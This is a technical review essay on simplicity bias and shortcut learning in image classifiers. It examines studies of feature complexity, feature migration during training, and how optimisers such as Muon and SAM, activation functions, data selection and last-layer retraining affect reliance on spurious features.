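*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that explained variance can be a misleading check on a sparse autoencoder. In some models, up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, so an autoencoder can explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. The features ranked most important also replicated poorly. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart when the researchers trained a second autoencoder, compared with about 27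 of 50 randomly chosen features. A ResNet-50 may not have such a dominant direction, but a ranking of its features by importance ought to be repeated with a second extraction before anyone relies on it.

Features with little variance may also be harder to recover reliably. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) studies two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with several autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point. It looks for features whose removal has the same effect in all of them. These reproducible features reconstructed more of the variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size for all five autoencoders in one layer of DINOv2, and for four autoencoders in a layer of SigLIP. If factorisation behaves similarly, high-K features, which tend to have low variance unless standardised, are also the most likely to change between extractions.

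An extraction method can also divide one feature into several. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists this splitting as one way the directions found by a sparse autoencoder can fail to match the features a network computes. It also warns that the size of $z_i$ need not reflect how much a feature matters to the computation. Lampinen and colleagues note in the follow-up that the different ways of computing a nonlinear feature spread its variance over more dimensions, so complex features seem especially prone to splitting. If the factorisation divided an ear detector into ten directions, each would have about a tenth of the detector's importance, and removing all ten would lower accuracy. Fel and colleagues found this pattern and attributed it to support features, but nobody appears to have checked how much of it comes from splitting.

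Testing features by intervention does not fully solve these problems. Researchers can switch off a feature and see whether the network's answer changes, but they usually test only features that an extraction method has already found. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. A strong intervention on one feature can also override the influence of others, making that feature seem like the only cause. Extraction methods may find simple features more easily than complex ones, which would make a network look more dependent on simple features than it is.

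## Watching features appear during training

Analyzing a finished network can reveal that its important features tend to be simple, but not whether simplicity made them important or importance made them simple. Records of training can help distinguish these explanations because they show whether the simplicity or the importance came first.

### What networks fit first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, often cited under the name of their co-author Kalimeris, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. Let $F$ be the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's prediction and $Y$ the true label. They computed

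$$\mu = I(F; Y) - I(F; Y \mid L).$$

The first term is the information that the network's predictions give about the label. The second is the information they still give about the label once the linear classifier's prediction is known. If the network adds nothing to the linear classifier, the second term is zero and $\mu$ equals $I(F;Y)$, the network's whole performance. Dividing $\mu$ by $I(F;Y)$ gives the share of that performance that the linear classifier explains.

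Even an unrelated classifier explains some of a network's performance, because two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree. If each is right 75% of the time and they err independently, the share explained is 0.24. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared the linear classifier with a random one of the same accuracy. The task was to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network first performed as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 0.80 of the network's performance and the random one explained 0.31.

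Several linear classifiers do equally well on that task, and the researchers picked the one that best fitted the network, which favours a high figure. But they saw the same pattern when the task was to tell low digits from high ones or animals from objects, and each of those tasks has a single best linear classifier.

After this phase the networks improved in ways that the linear classifier could not explain. They also kept what they had learned, since $\mu$ stayed near the linear classifier's performance even while the networks fitted every training image. When the researchers replaced the linear classifier with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, each explained the progress of an 18-layer network up to some point, and the deeper ones did so for longer. Early in training, a network's predictions on real images mostly agree with those of a linear classifier, but the function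 it computes need not be linear, and its decision boundary may be very complicated.

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied which image properties a network uses at each stage of training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it, then tested each trained network on real CIFAR-10 photographs. The simplest imitation consisted of images sampled from a normal distribution fitted to each class, which preserves only the class's average image and the correlations between pairs of pixels. The other two came from image generators that also reproduce more complex patterns.

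| Training images | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution for each class | about 50 |
| Generative adversarial networks | about 1,000 |
| Diffusion model | about 2,000 |

With 128 images per step, 50 steps cover about an eighth of the training set. During that time, training on real photographs made the network no more accurate than training on data that kept only their averages and pairwise correlations. Equal accuracy is indirect evidence of what the networks learned, though, because two equally accurate networks can get different images right.

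The order was the same in four other architectures, including a vision transformer. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet went through the stages in the same order, but faster. Pretraining may therefore reduce the harm from a simple spurious feature, as Qiu and colleagues found, without changing the order of learning. Belrose and colleagues took up the same idea in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024).

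A network can start using more complex statistics without its function becoming more complex. Refinetti and colleagues show this with a single artificial neuron, whose boundary between two classes is always straight. At first the direction of the boundary depends on the difference between the class averages. The boundary then turns as the neuron learns to use correlations between inputs, and later higher-order patterns.

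Both studies suggest that a network trained on Waterbirds would learn the background early. Ocean and forest scenes differ in average colour, which a linear classifier can detect from the pixels, while a beak that changes position from picture to picture hardly affects the average. But in some examples from the solvable models, a network learns a spurious feature first and later corrects the mistake, so a network may not rely at the end of training on a feature it learned early.

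### When a feature becomes readable

These early studies compared whole classifiers and did not follow individual features. Fel and colleagues did so for the 10,000 features that they had extracted from their finished ResNet-50. They went back to the network as it was after each of its 90 training epochs and fitted linear probes from its second-to-last layer to the final values of each feature. Their time-to-decode score is

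$$\Lambda(x, z) = 1 - \frac{1}{e}\sum_{i=1}^{e} I_{\mathcal{V}}\big(f_n^{(i)}(x) \to z\big),$$

where $e$ is the number of epochs and $f_n^{(i)}(x)$ stands for the activations of the second-to-last layer after epoch $i$. The formula is that of the complexity score K with epochs in place of layers. A feature with variance 1 that probes can't read at all for 30 epochs and read perfectly for the other 60 would score 0.33.

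The correlation between $\Lambda$ and K was nearly 0.5, so complex features tended to become readable later. However, a correlation of that size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in either score.

Some of the correlation may arise because both scores multiply $R^2$ by the variance of the feature. A feature with variance 1 and an average $R^2$ of 0.6 over the layers and 0.7 over the epochs has a K of 0.40 and a $\Lambda$ of 0.30. With a variance of 0.25 and the same $R^2$ values, K would be 0.85 and $\Lambda$ about 0.83. Both scores rise, although probes can decode the feature in the same layers and at the same epochs as before. Unequal variances would produce a positive correlation even if complexity had nothing to do with timing. The two averages also share a term, the last layer at the last epoch. Standardising the features and leaving out the shared term would show how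 much of the correlation remains.

The score also doesn't distinguish features learned in the first epoch from features that were already readable before training, as the easy feature was in Lampinen and colleagues' artificial tasks. Probing the ImageNet network at its random starting weights would separate the two cases.

### Sedimentation

Fel and colleagues also compared complexity with importance at two points in training, using features extracted from the network at each point. After epoch 1 they saw no link, because important features were spread over the whole range of complexity. By epoch 90 the simple features were clearly more important.

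If networks begin with the simplest cues, it seems odd that complexity and importance were not linked at the end of epoch 1. The earliest phase of training may already have ended by then, because one epoch of ImageNet contains 1.2 million images, nearly 200 times as many as ResNet-18 saw in its first 50 steps on CIFAR-10. Another possible reason is that the network's features were still relatively simple on average, which may have left less variation in complexity for importance to correlate with.

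Between these two points, the researchers extracted 10,000 new features at every epoch. The average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% of features fell as training went on. Fel and colleagues call this sedimentation, because the features that matter most seem to settle in layers near the input. They compare it to a search for programs with low Levin complexity, meaning programs that are both short and fast.

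The falling curve shows the average complexity of the hundred most important features, and the features in that group can change from epoch to epoch. If grass detectors replaced ear detectors in the group, the average would fall even if no feature moved to an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues mention prevalence as another possible factor.

Growth in a feature's variance could also lower the curve, because K depends on the feature's scale. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the easy feature's share of the variance kept growing during training.

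A more direct test would use the method behind $\Lambda$, keeping the final features fixed and standardised, but would probe every layer at every epoch instead of only the second-to-last layer. If sedimentation is real, the important features should become decodable by probes at earlier and earlier layers as training proceeds.

### Whether importance makes features simple

If networks do move the features they use to earlier layers, the suspected circularity in K is real, and low measured complexity is partly an effect of importance, not only its cause. Suppose a network can compute two features that start out equally hard to read, but one predicts the labels better. Training strengthens that feature and adjusts earlier layers to compute it. By epoch 90, it has both lower K and higher importance than the other feature.

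This account predicts the change between epoch 1 and epoch 90, from no link to a clear one. But a real preference for simple features might also take many epochs to show up in the last layer's weights, so the timing alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. A better test would check whether a feature's complexity at, say, epoch 10 predicts how much importance it gains afterwards, and whether its importance at epoch 10 predicts how far its complexity then falls. Both could be true. Fel and colleagues had the network's state at every epoch, which this test requires, but they do not report the comparison.

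They note that K's assumption about layers fails early in training, which makes the early measurements harder to interpret. Poor measurements of complexity after epoch 1 could hide an existing link between complexity and importance.

The reversed-cause argument weakens the evidence from the dissected ImageNet network much more than the evidence from artificial datasets. Shah and colleagues fixed each feature's number of slabs before training, so a network's reliance on a feature could not have reduced that number.

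### Following features through a vision transformer

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked individual features across layers and epochs. They trained a ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, on ImageNet for 300 epochs, reaching 72.55% accuracy. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer at each checkpoint they examined. The autoencoders took only the class token as input, a vector that the transformer carries through all its layers alongside the image patches. Each autoencoder provided up to 960 candidate features.

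To follow a feature, they recorded how strongly it responded to each of 50,000 validation images and looked for the same pattern of responses at other layers and epochs. They did this in two ways and kept the better match:

- applying the original autoencoder to the activations at the other layer and epoch;
- searching for the most similar feature in the autoencoder trained there.

They used the strongest matches to compute the feature's average layer near the start and near the end of the period when it was active. They counted the feature as migrating if this average moved by more than one layer and the feature was not spread thinly over many layers.

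Most migration was towards earlier layers, and most of it happened early in training. At the layers and epochs where migration was strongest, features shifted by about 2.5 layers on average. No more than about 4% of features at any layer and epoch migrated towards deeper layers. Features in the deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in the shallow ones. A second transformer, trained on ten broad categories of ImageNet images, showed the same general pattern, but the features that moved to earlier layers came mostly from later layers, whereas on full ImageNet they came mostly from early ones.

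The researchers also sorted features by whether they responded to a single class, to a group of related classes or to neither. In the samples they plotted, 70 of 825 features responded to a single class after epoch 1, and 461 of 1,406 did after epoch 300. They saw no notable link between these types and migration.

Järve and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of Fel and colleagues. They confirm that features in a second architecture become most detectable in earlier layers as training proceeds. They matched features individually, which was not done for the falling ResNet-50 curve, but they measured neither complexity nor importance. The reversed-cause argument holds only if important features move further than unimportant ones, because if every feature moved two layers earlier, the ranking by complexity would hardly change. The result for feature types doesn't show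 whether important features move further, since a feature for a single class may or may not matter much to the class score.

A shift in the average layer also doesn't translate directly into a lower K. If a feature was readable in layers 7 to 9 and later only in layers 4 to 6, it would have moved three layers earlier but would still be readable in only three of the 12 layers. K falls only if the feature becomes readable in an early layer and stays readable in later ones.

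The measurements are also uncertain. Järve and colleagues had limited computing time, so they stopped training the autoencoders before full convergence, and they write that stronger claims would need several random starts. Choosing the best match from hundreds of candidates will also find some resemblances by chance.

### Spurious features that are easier than the core feature

Unlike the studies discussed so far, Murali and colleagues labelled features as spurious or core. They argue that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the core feature. They tested this on images made of two halves, much like those of Shah and colleagues. The bottom half held the core feature and the top half held the spurious one, and each feature predicted the label perfectly.

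They first measured the difficulty of each source dataset on its own, as its average prediction depth. They then trained ResNet-18 on the combined images and blacked out the top half at test time. The table gives averages over four runs. The images are coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and handwritten Japanese characters from KMNIST.

| Spurious half (average depth) | Core half (average depth) | Accuracy from the core half alone |
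|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.0% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.3% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.8% |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so the network usually could not use the core half at all when the spurious half was easier. A harder spurious half did almost no damage. This is good evidence for simplicity bias, because both halves are equally predictive and the measure of difficulty does not come from the network under test. The same facts also make it much less vulnerable to the reversed-cause argument.

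The last row is less clear, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small gap in depth, which let different random starts lead to different features. That may be right, but the gap there was 1.1, and it was only 1.7 between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the networks consistently ignored the core feature. The behaviour would have to change fairly abruptly between those two values.

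Blacking out the spurious half is also a mild test. It shows whether the network can classify from the core half alone, but a network that uses both halves might pass and still misclassify images whose halves disagree. Replacing the spurious half with one from the opposite class would reveal this.

The claim that only easier spurious features do harm also assumes that the core feature is a perfect predictor, so that a harder feature adds no useful information. When the core feature is imperfect, a harder spurious feature can also do harm, as in the watermark experiment of Marty and colleagues.

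### Low prediction depth as an early warning

Murali and colleagues turned this finding into a method for detecting shortcuts. They plotted the number of training images at each prediction depth and looked for peaks in the first few layers. When a task should be difficult, such a peak suggests that the network has found an easy cue. They then used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contributed to a prediction, to see what the cue might be.

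A network was trained on KMNIST characters with a white patch whose position depended on the class. Nearly all its depths were in the first layers. It scored about 8% on the original characters, slightly below chance for ten classes, while a network trained without patches scored about 98%.

They also trained 121-layer networks on chest X-rays. In one dataset, the COVID-19 and healthy cases came from different collections. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one hospital database and 90% of the healthy images came from a different one. Both networks showed a high peak within the first four layers, and the highlighted regions lay outside the lungs. These diseases mainly affect the lungs, so the networks had probably learned to recognise the source of each image.

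The third X-ray test used a naturally occurring cue. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that often shows in the image. The network's AUC was 0.94 when the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. The average prediction depth was 53.4 for the dataset where every pneumothorax patient had a drain and 75.3 for the one where none did. Patients with drains may also have had more visible disease, which could explain part of both differences.

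After one epoch, the depths for the pneumothorax network already had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two, which the researchers link to irrelevant marks and chest drains, stayed almost the same size for the rest of training, while the peak at layer 88 grew as the network settled its predictions for harder images. Accuracy and AUC gave no early sign of these shortcuts. In the other datasets the researchers examined, the suspicious peak was visible by the second epoch.

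If the network had first relied on the drains through a long computation and later shortened it, the early peaks should have grown during training. They stayed stable, so sedimentation does not seem to explain the low depth in this network, at least after the first epoch. This evidence is indirect, because prediction depth rates images rather than features.

The method also worked on photographs. Murali and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell cows from birds, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the birds on water. The distribution of depths peaked at the first layer, and the network scored 97.2% on the training images but 59.9% on photographs with the backgrounds swapped. When they balanced the backgrounds in the training set, the depths moved to later layers and the score on swapped backgrounds rose to 80.2%. A network trained to tell dogs from lizards, with a similar background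 cue, also had an early peak and scored 63.9% when the cue was reversed.

A low depth is suspicious only if the task should be harder. Plain MNIST has an average depth of 2.2 without any shortcut. Someone therefore has to judge what depth is reasonable for the task, and then interpret the highlighted regions. Murali and colleagues tested mostly datasets in which they knew or expected a shortcut, and did not report a false-alarm rate for a larger collection of clean datasets.

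The cue also has to be easy for the network in question, and a cue that is easy for that network may be hard for a very small one. An alternative to prediction depth, measuring how uncertain a group of small convolutional networks was about each image, revealed the simple marks on the X-rays but missed the chest drains. A small network trained to detect drains reached an AUC of only 0.58, barely above chance. A chest drain is a fairly complex feature, but it can still serve as a shortcut, presumably because a collapsed lung is even harder to recognise.

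## Changing the bias to see whether reliance changes

If simplicity bias causes shortcut learning, weakening the bias should make a network rely less on shortcuts, and strengthening it should do the opposite. Researchers can test this by changing the optimiser or the architecture while keeping the training data fixed, so that each feature stays as predictive as before. Ideally they would measure both the strength of the bias and how much the network relies on a known spurious feature, but most studies have measured only one of these.

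### Muon and the spurious pixel

The optimiser Muon has spread quickly because it often trains networks faster than older methods. It differs from SGD in how it uses the gradient. For most layers the gradient is a matrix $G$, and a singular value decomposition writes it as

$$G = USV^\top,$$

a set of separate directions, each with a size called its singular value. SGD moves the weights furthest along the directions with the largest singular values. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values to 1, at least approximately, and updates the weights by

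$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,UV^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the singular values are 10 and 0.1, SGD moves 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second, and Muon moves equally far along both.

With ordinary gradient descent, the two-layer linear network described earlier almost fully learned a feature with a covariance of 0.8 with the label before it made much progress on a feature with a covariance of 0.4. *To Use or not to Use Muon* proves that under a simplified Muon, each feature's effective weight instead grows as $t^2$ until it reaches its final value, so the weaker feature is fully learned at $t = \sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, when the stronger one is only half learned.

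The researchers then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with one added pixel, whose position indicated the digit. Both features predicted the label perfectly in training. To see which a network relied on, they tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit. At the default brightness, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, even when trained ten times as long. The Muon network followed the pixel more often. As the pixel got brighter, the advantage switched to Muon, which did better on the digits. The same switch occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

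So weakening the bias increased reliance on a faint spurious pixel and reduced reliance on a bright one. This is hard to reconcile with a bias toward features that take little computation. Reading one pixel takes the same computation at any brightness, and surely less than reading a digit, so a network with that bias should have relied on the pixel whatever its brightness. Networks trained with SGD instead relied on whichever feature was stronger. The bias that Muon removes therefore seems to concern amplification, and the experiment provides little evidence about complexity in the narrow sense.

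Linear probes decoded both the digit and the pixel perfectly from the last hidden layer with either optimiser. The optimiser changed how much the output depended on each feature, although the network had learned both.

In another of the paper's experiments, removing the bias made a linear network generalise worse. The network had to learn one simple mapping between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output from only some of the pairings. With SGD it learned the shared rule and handled the remaining pairings correctly, while with simplified Muon it memorised the training pairings and failed on the rest.

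### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes where the optimiser measures the gradient. It first takes a small step uphill, to weights with a higher loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the length of the uphill step. SAM's original aim was to find flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights change the loss little. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) propose in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM also helps networks learn features that SGD neglects.

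Their explanation uses a network that computes an easy signal $\Phi_e$ and a hard signal $\Phi_h$ separately and combines them with last-layer weights $v_e$ and $v_h$. The gradient for the hidden weights is then proportional to

$$\lambda\,\big(v_e \nabla\Phi_e + v_h \nabla\Phi_h\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

where $m$ is the margin. The factor $\lambda$ is the one that causes gradient starvation.

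Suppose an example has an easy signal of 2 and a hard signal of 0.5, with last-layer weights of 1 and 0.5. The margin is 2.25 and $\lambda$ is 0.095. An uphill step of length 0.5 in the last layer alone mainly reduces the weight on the easy signal, because that signal is stronger. The weights become 0.51 and 0.38, the margin falls to 1.22 and $\lambda$ rises to 0.23. The push on the easy feature, $\lambda v_e$, grows by 23%, while the push on the hard feature, $\lambda v_h$, grows by 81%. Examples that the network already classifies well therefore regain some influence on the update, and the hard feature gets a larger share of it.

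Springer and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which a straight-line feature and a spiral feature each predicted the label perfectly. SGD learned the straight-line feature well but the spiral badly. The version of SAM that perturbs only the last layer learned both, and it learned the spiral better as $\rho$ grew. When the researchers simulated SAM's changes to example weights and feature weights separately, each helped about equally, and together they matched SAM.

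On images, they trained probes on data in which the two features were unrelated. The table gives the probes' error rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Feature | After SGD | After SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird (core) | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Waterbirds | background (spurious) | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CelebA | hair colour (core) | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| CelebA | gender (spurious) | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
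| MNIST-CIFAR | photograph | 12.7 | 10.2 |

These figures describe what the last layer contains. As Springer and colleagues point out, they don't show how much the classifier relies on each feature. SAM also improved the easier feature in Waterbirds and CelebA and lowered the ordinary test error, so part of the gain may come from better training in general.

Springer and colleagues label a feature "easy" if probes decode it more accurately after training with SGD. By this measure, the core feature is the easier one in Waterbirds and CelebA. This may not contradict the idea that backgrounds are simpler than birds, because the networks were trained to predict the bird, and that training favors a clear representation of the bird in their last layers. The measure has the same circularity as K, and probes on an untrained network would be a fairer test.

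### Learning a new activation function

Changing the architecture is another way to alter the bias. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, replaced ReLU with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the curve fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the curve to reduce the network's loss on validation images. They measured complexity by the function's sensitivity, using a version of the measure that Chang and colleagues later criticised.

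On four ordinary image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned curves were hardly better than ReLU. Starting from ReLU, the procedure arrived at a smoother version that closely resembles the widely used GELU. When the same networks had to output the class as a number instead of choosing among classes, the learned curves gave clear gains and produced more complex functions. ReLU's bias therefore appears to suit image classification, at least for small fully connected networks. But the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so these tests couldn't show whether the networks relied on a shortcut.

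Teney and colleagues tested whether changing a network's bias changes which feature it relies on. They made collages of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, both of which predicted the label in training. A ReLU network relied on the digit and scored no better than chance (10%) on test images where only the photograph was informative. They then learned one activation function to favour the digit and another to favour the photograph. Networks trained on the same collages with the second function relied more on the photograph.

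The training images were identical and only the activation function differed, so that difference caused the change in reliance. This result also counts against the view that gradient descent alone makes the preference for the digit inevitable. However, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs without the ambiguity, and with enough further training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit.

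Teney and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning is a side effect of simplicity bias, which goes somewhat beyond what their experiment shows. They tuned the activation function on validation images where only the photograph predicted the label, so the procedure rewarded use of the photograph rather than complexity itself. In their own results on house numbers, networks with equal measured complexity but different activation functions reached different accuracies, so an activation function evidently changes more than simplicity. One of those other changes could have made the photograph easier to use.

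### More and less bias in CLIP

Chang and colleagues varied the bias in much larger networks, the image encoders of CLIP. To measure it, they divide each image into coarse, medium and fine detail by spatial frequency. They then change one band at a time, moving it in small steps from its content in one image towards its content in another, and add up the movement of the class score $s$:

$$S_{\text{band}} = \text{average of } \frac{1}{\lVert x_1^{\text{band}} - x_2^{\text{band}}\rVert}\sum_q |s_{q+1} - s_q|.$$

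The strength of the bias is $S_{\text{coarse}} / S_{\text{fine}}$, so a network has a strong bias if its answers respond much more to coarse detail than to fine detail. The ratio cancels the size of the outputs, so a network with large outputs doesn't look complex for that reason alone.

They smoothed the corner of the ReLU function in the residual networks and rescaled the normalised activations in the vision transformer. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised the 50-layer network's ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. The older measure hardly changed (0.31 in both cases).

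The next table compares the original setting with the best setting for each network. The CIFAR-10 score is the average over its usual test set and two newer ones. iWildCam is a dataset of wildlife photographs. Its scores are F1 scores, which account for both missed animals and false alarms, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The last row gives accuracy under PGD, an attack that uses the network's gradients to find small changes to an image that make the network misclassify it.

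| Task | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 to 92.1, more bias | 91.8 to 92.7, more bias | 93.7 to 94.0, more bias |
| iWildCam | 34.9 to 36.6, more bias | 35.9 to 39.5, more bias | 35.3 to 36.7, less bias |
| PGD attack | 41.2, original best | 33.9 to 35.5, slightly more bias | 21.7 to 32.5, less bias |

More bias also helped both residual networks on images with noise, blur or fog. Under the PGD attack, strong smoothing sharply cut ResNet-50's accuracy, to 26.6%. Most of the other changes are small, and picking the best of several settings will produce some gain by chance. At the chosen setting, ResNet-50's average score on iWildCam combines a rise from 42.5 to 46.2 in familiar conditions with a slight fall, from 27.4 to 27.0, in unfamiliar ones.

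A stronger bias mostly didn't hurt performance on unfamiliar images, which is evidence against the idea that it always leads to more harmful shortcuts. But none of these tests includes a labeled spurious feature, so they can't show whether reliance on one went up or down. Coarse detail is also a doubtful proxy for simplicity, because fine detail such as stripes can be easy to detect.

The bias isn't a fixed property of an architecture by this measure either. The sensitivities that Chang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 images give a ratio of about 0.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.1 for ResNet-101 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the ratios are 1.59 and 0.57, so ResNet-50 now has the higher one.

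### Using the bias to choose better training images

Many methods for reducing reliance on spurious features leave the network's bias alone and use it to find the training images that contradict the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi published one in June 2026. It needs no labels for the spurious feature, and it works as follows:

1. Train a first network that exaggerates the bias. After each epoch, give image $i$ the weight $\exp(-\ell_i/\text{median loss})$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss, so that images the network already finds easy count for more.
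2. Freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's class scores.
3. Average each image's loss over training, separately for the two networks. A high first score suggests that the image lacks the easy spurious cue, and a high second score suggests that its core feature is hard to recognise.
4. Divide the images into two groups by their losses in the first network. Fill the new training set from the high-loss group, then use the second score to choose any remaining images from the other group.
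5. Train an ordinary network on the selected images.

Step 2 changes how much each image contributes to the second network's training. Suppose the first network has learned only the background of Waterbirds and gives 95% probability to the label the background suggests. Before the second network has learned anything, the combined error is 0.05 on an ordinary image and 0.95 on an exception, such as a gull in a forest. Each exception therefore contributes 19 times as much as an ordinary image. Since ordinary images are 19 times as common, the two groups contribute equally in total, and the background gives the second network no advantage at the start.

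This procedure depends on the network learning the spurious feature first. Fazla and Hashemi checked this on Waterbirds by showing a network birds and backgrounds separately during training. For landbirds on land, the class scores from the background alone settled much sooner than those from the bird alone. This fits simplicity bias, although the background also usually covers more of the picture.

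The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, as reported by Fazla and Hashemi. Their method and the group-balanced subset used a tenth of the training images. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are other benchmarks with spurious correlations. Logit correction is an earlier method that uses the same idea as step 2.

| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
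| Standard training, balanced by class | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Logit correction | 90.5 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| Subset chosen with group labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's subset | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

The method outperformed standard training on all four datasets, and by more than 25 percentage points on coloured MNIST. Some comparison figures for Waterbirds and coloured MNIST come from other papers, so small differences between the rows mean little.

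The improvement on Waterbirds probably comes from a larger share of exceptions, images whose background doesn't match the bird, in the new training set. The new set is a tenth of the full one, or about 480 images, and the full set contains about 240 exceptions. If the method found all of them, they would make up half of the new set, and the background would match the bird only half the time. The background would then do little to help the final network classify birds, however simple a feature it is. A group-balanced subset, chosen using group labels and without any estimate of how hard each feature is, did about as well on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B. The difficulty scores may matter more on the other two datasets, where the group-balanced subset did worse.

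Selecting training images can also increase reliance on the background. Fazla and Hashemi selected images using EL2N, an existing difficulty score based on the network's prediction errors. On Waterbirds, training on the easiest tenth gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.9%, compared with 62.2% for a random tenth and 88.1% for the hardest tenth. But on MetaShift, the hardest tenth gave 35.2%, compared with 66.0% for a random tenth. An image can be hard because it contradicts the shortcut or because the object is hard to recognise, and a single score does not distinguish between these cases.

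### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining makes a smaller change. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses it to reduce reliance on spurious features. Researchers first train a network as usual on the biased data, then freeze everything except the last layer and refit that layer on data in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label.

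This raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 81.2% to 92.1%, about as high as any method in the table above achieves. The hidden layers stay the same, so the information needed to recognise the birds must already have been in the last hidden layer. Springer and colleagues likewise conclude from this study and two others from 2022 that networks often represent the non-spurious features reasonably well, even when their predictions depend on spurious ones.

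A network can represent a feature and still underuse it. Suppose one unit in the last hidden layer is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer gives these units weights of 0.5 and 2, a gull in a forest scores $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Retraining the last layer on balanced data reduces the background's weight towards zero, and the same activations then give the right answer. Gradient starvation could produce the original weights.

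This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignored complex features altogether, because that study measured reliance, whereas last-layer retraining shows what a linear model can read from the hidden layer. On a similar MNIST-CIFAR dataset, the photograph was largely readable after ordinary SGD training. Springer and colleagues' probes identified it with an error of 12.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

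Reading a feature from a network doesn't prove that the network learned it in training, since Hermann and Lampinen could read some features from untrained networks. A fair test would compare the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on an untrained copy and on a network trained on photographs alone. Results for the photographs may not apply to the slabs, since retraining the last layer can't recover a slab feature if the hidden layers never compute it.

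Pretraining further limits the conclusion. Networks for Waterbirds and CelebA usually start from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains many kinds of bird. Successful retraining then shows that training on the biased data didn't erase the bird features the network already had, which is less surprising than learning them from that data despite the background.

Retraining also recovers less on some datasets. On MetaShift it raised worst-group accuracy by only 2 points, which is within the variation between training runs. On coloured MNIST, where colour agrees with the label in 99.5% of the training images, it reached 74.2%, while training the whole network with balanced groups reached 81.5%. These two figures come from different papers, but the gap suggests that the hidden layers may represent the digit poorly when there are so few exceptions. The method also needs a set of images in which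 the link between the spurious feature and the label is already broken, so the researcher has to know what the shortcut is.

Where last-layer retraining does work, a linear model can already decode both the bird and the background from the last hidden layer, as it could decode both features in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues. Simplicity bias would then act by amplifying the simpler feature, as it seemed to in those networks, rather than by preventing the network from learning the bird.

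### What a successful fix proves about the cause

A method can reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut without addressing why the network relies on it. Balancing the training images is the clearest example. It would work just as well against the complex watermarks of Marty and colleagues, because a network gains nothing by memorising a watermark that no longer helps to predict the label. Success with balanced data therefore confirms the already known fact that the network had been exploiting a correlation, but it is not evidence about whether the spurious feature was simple.

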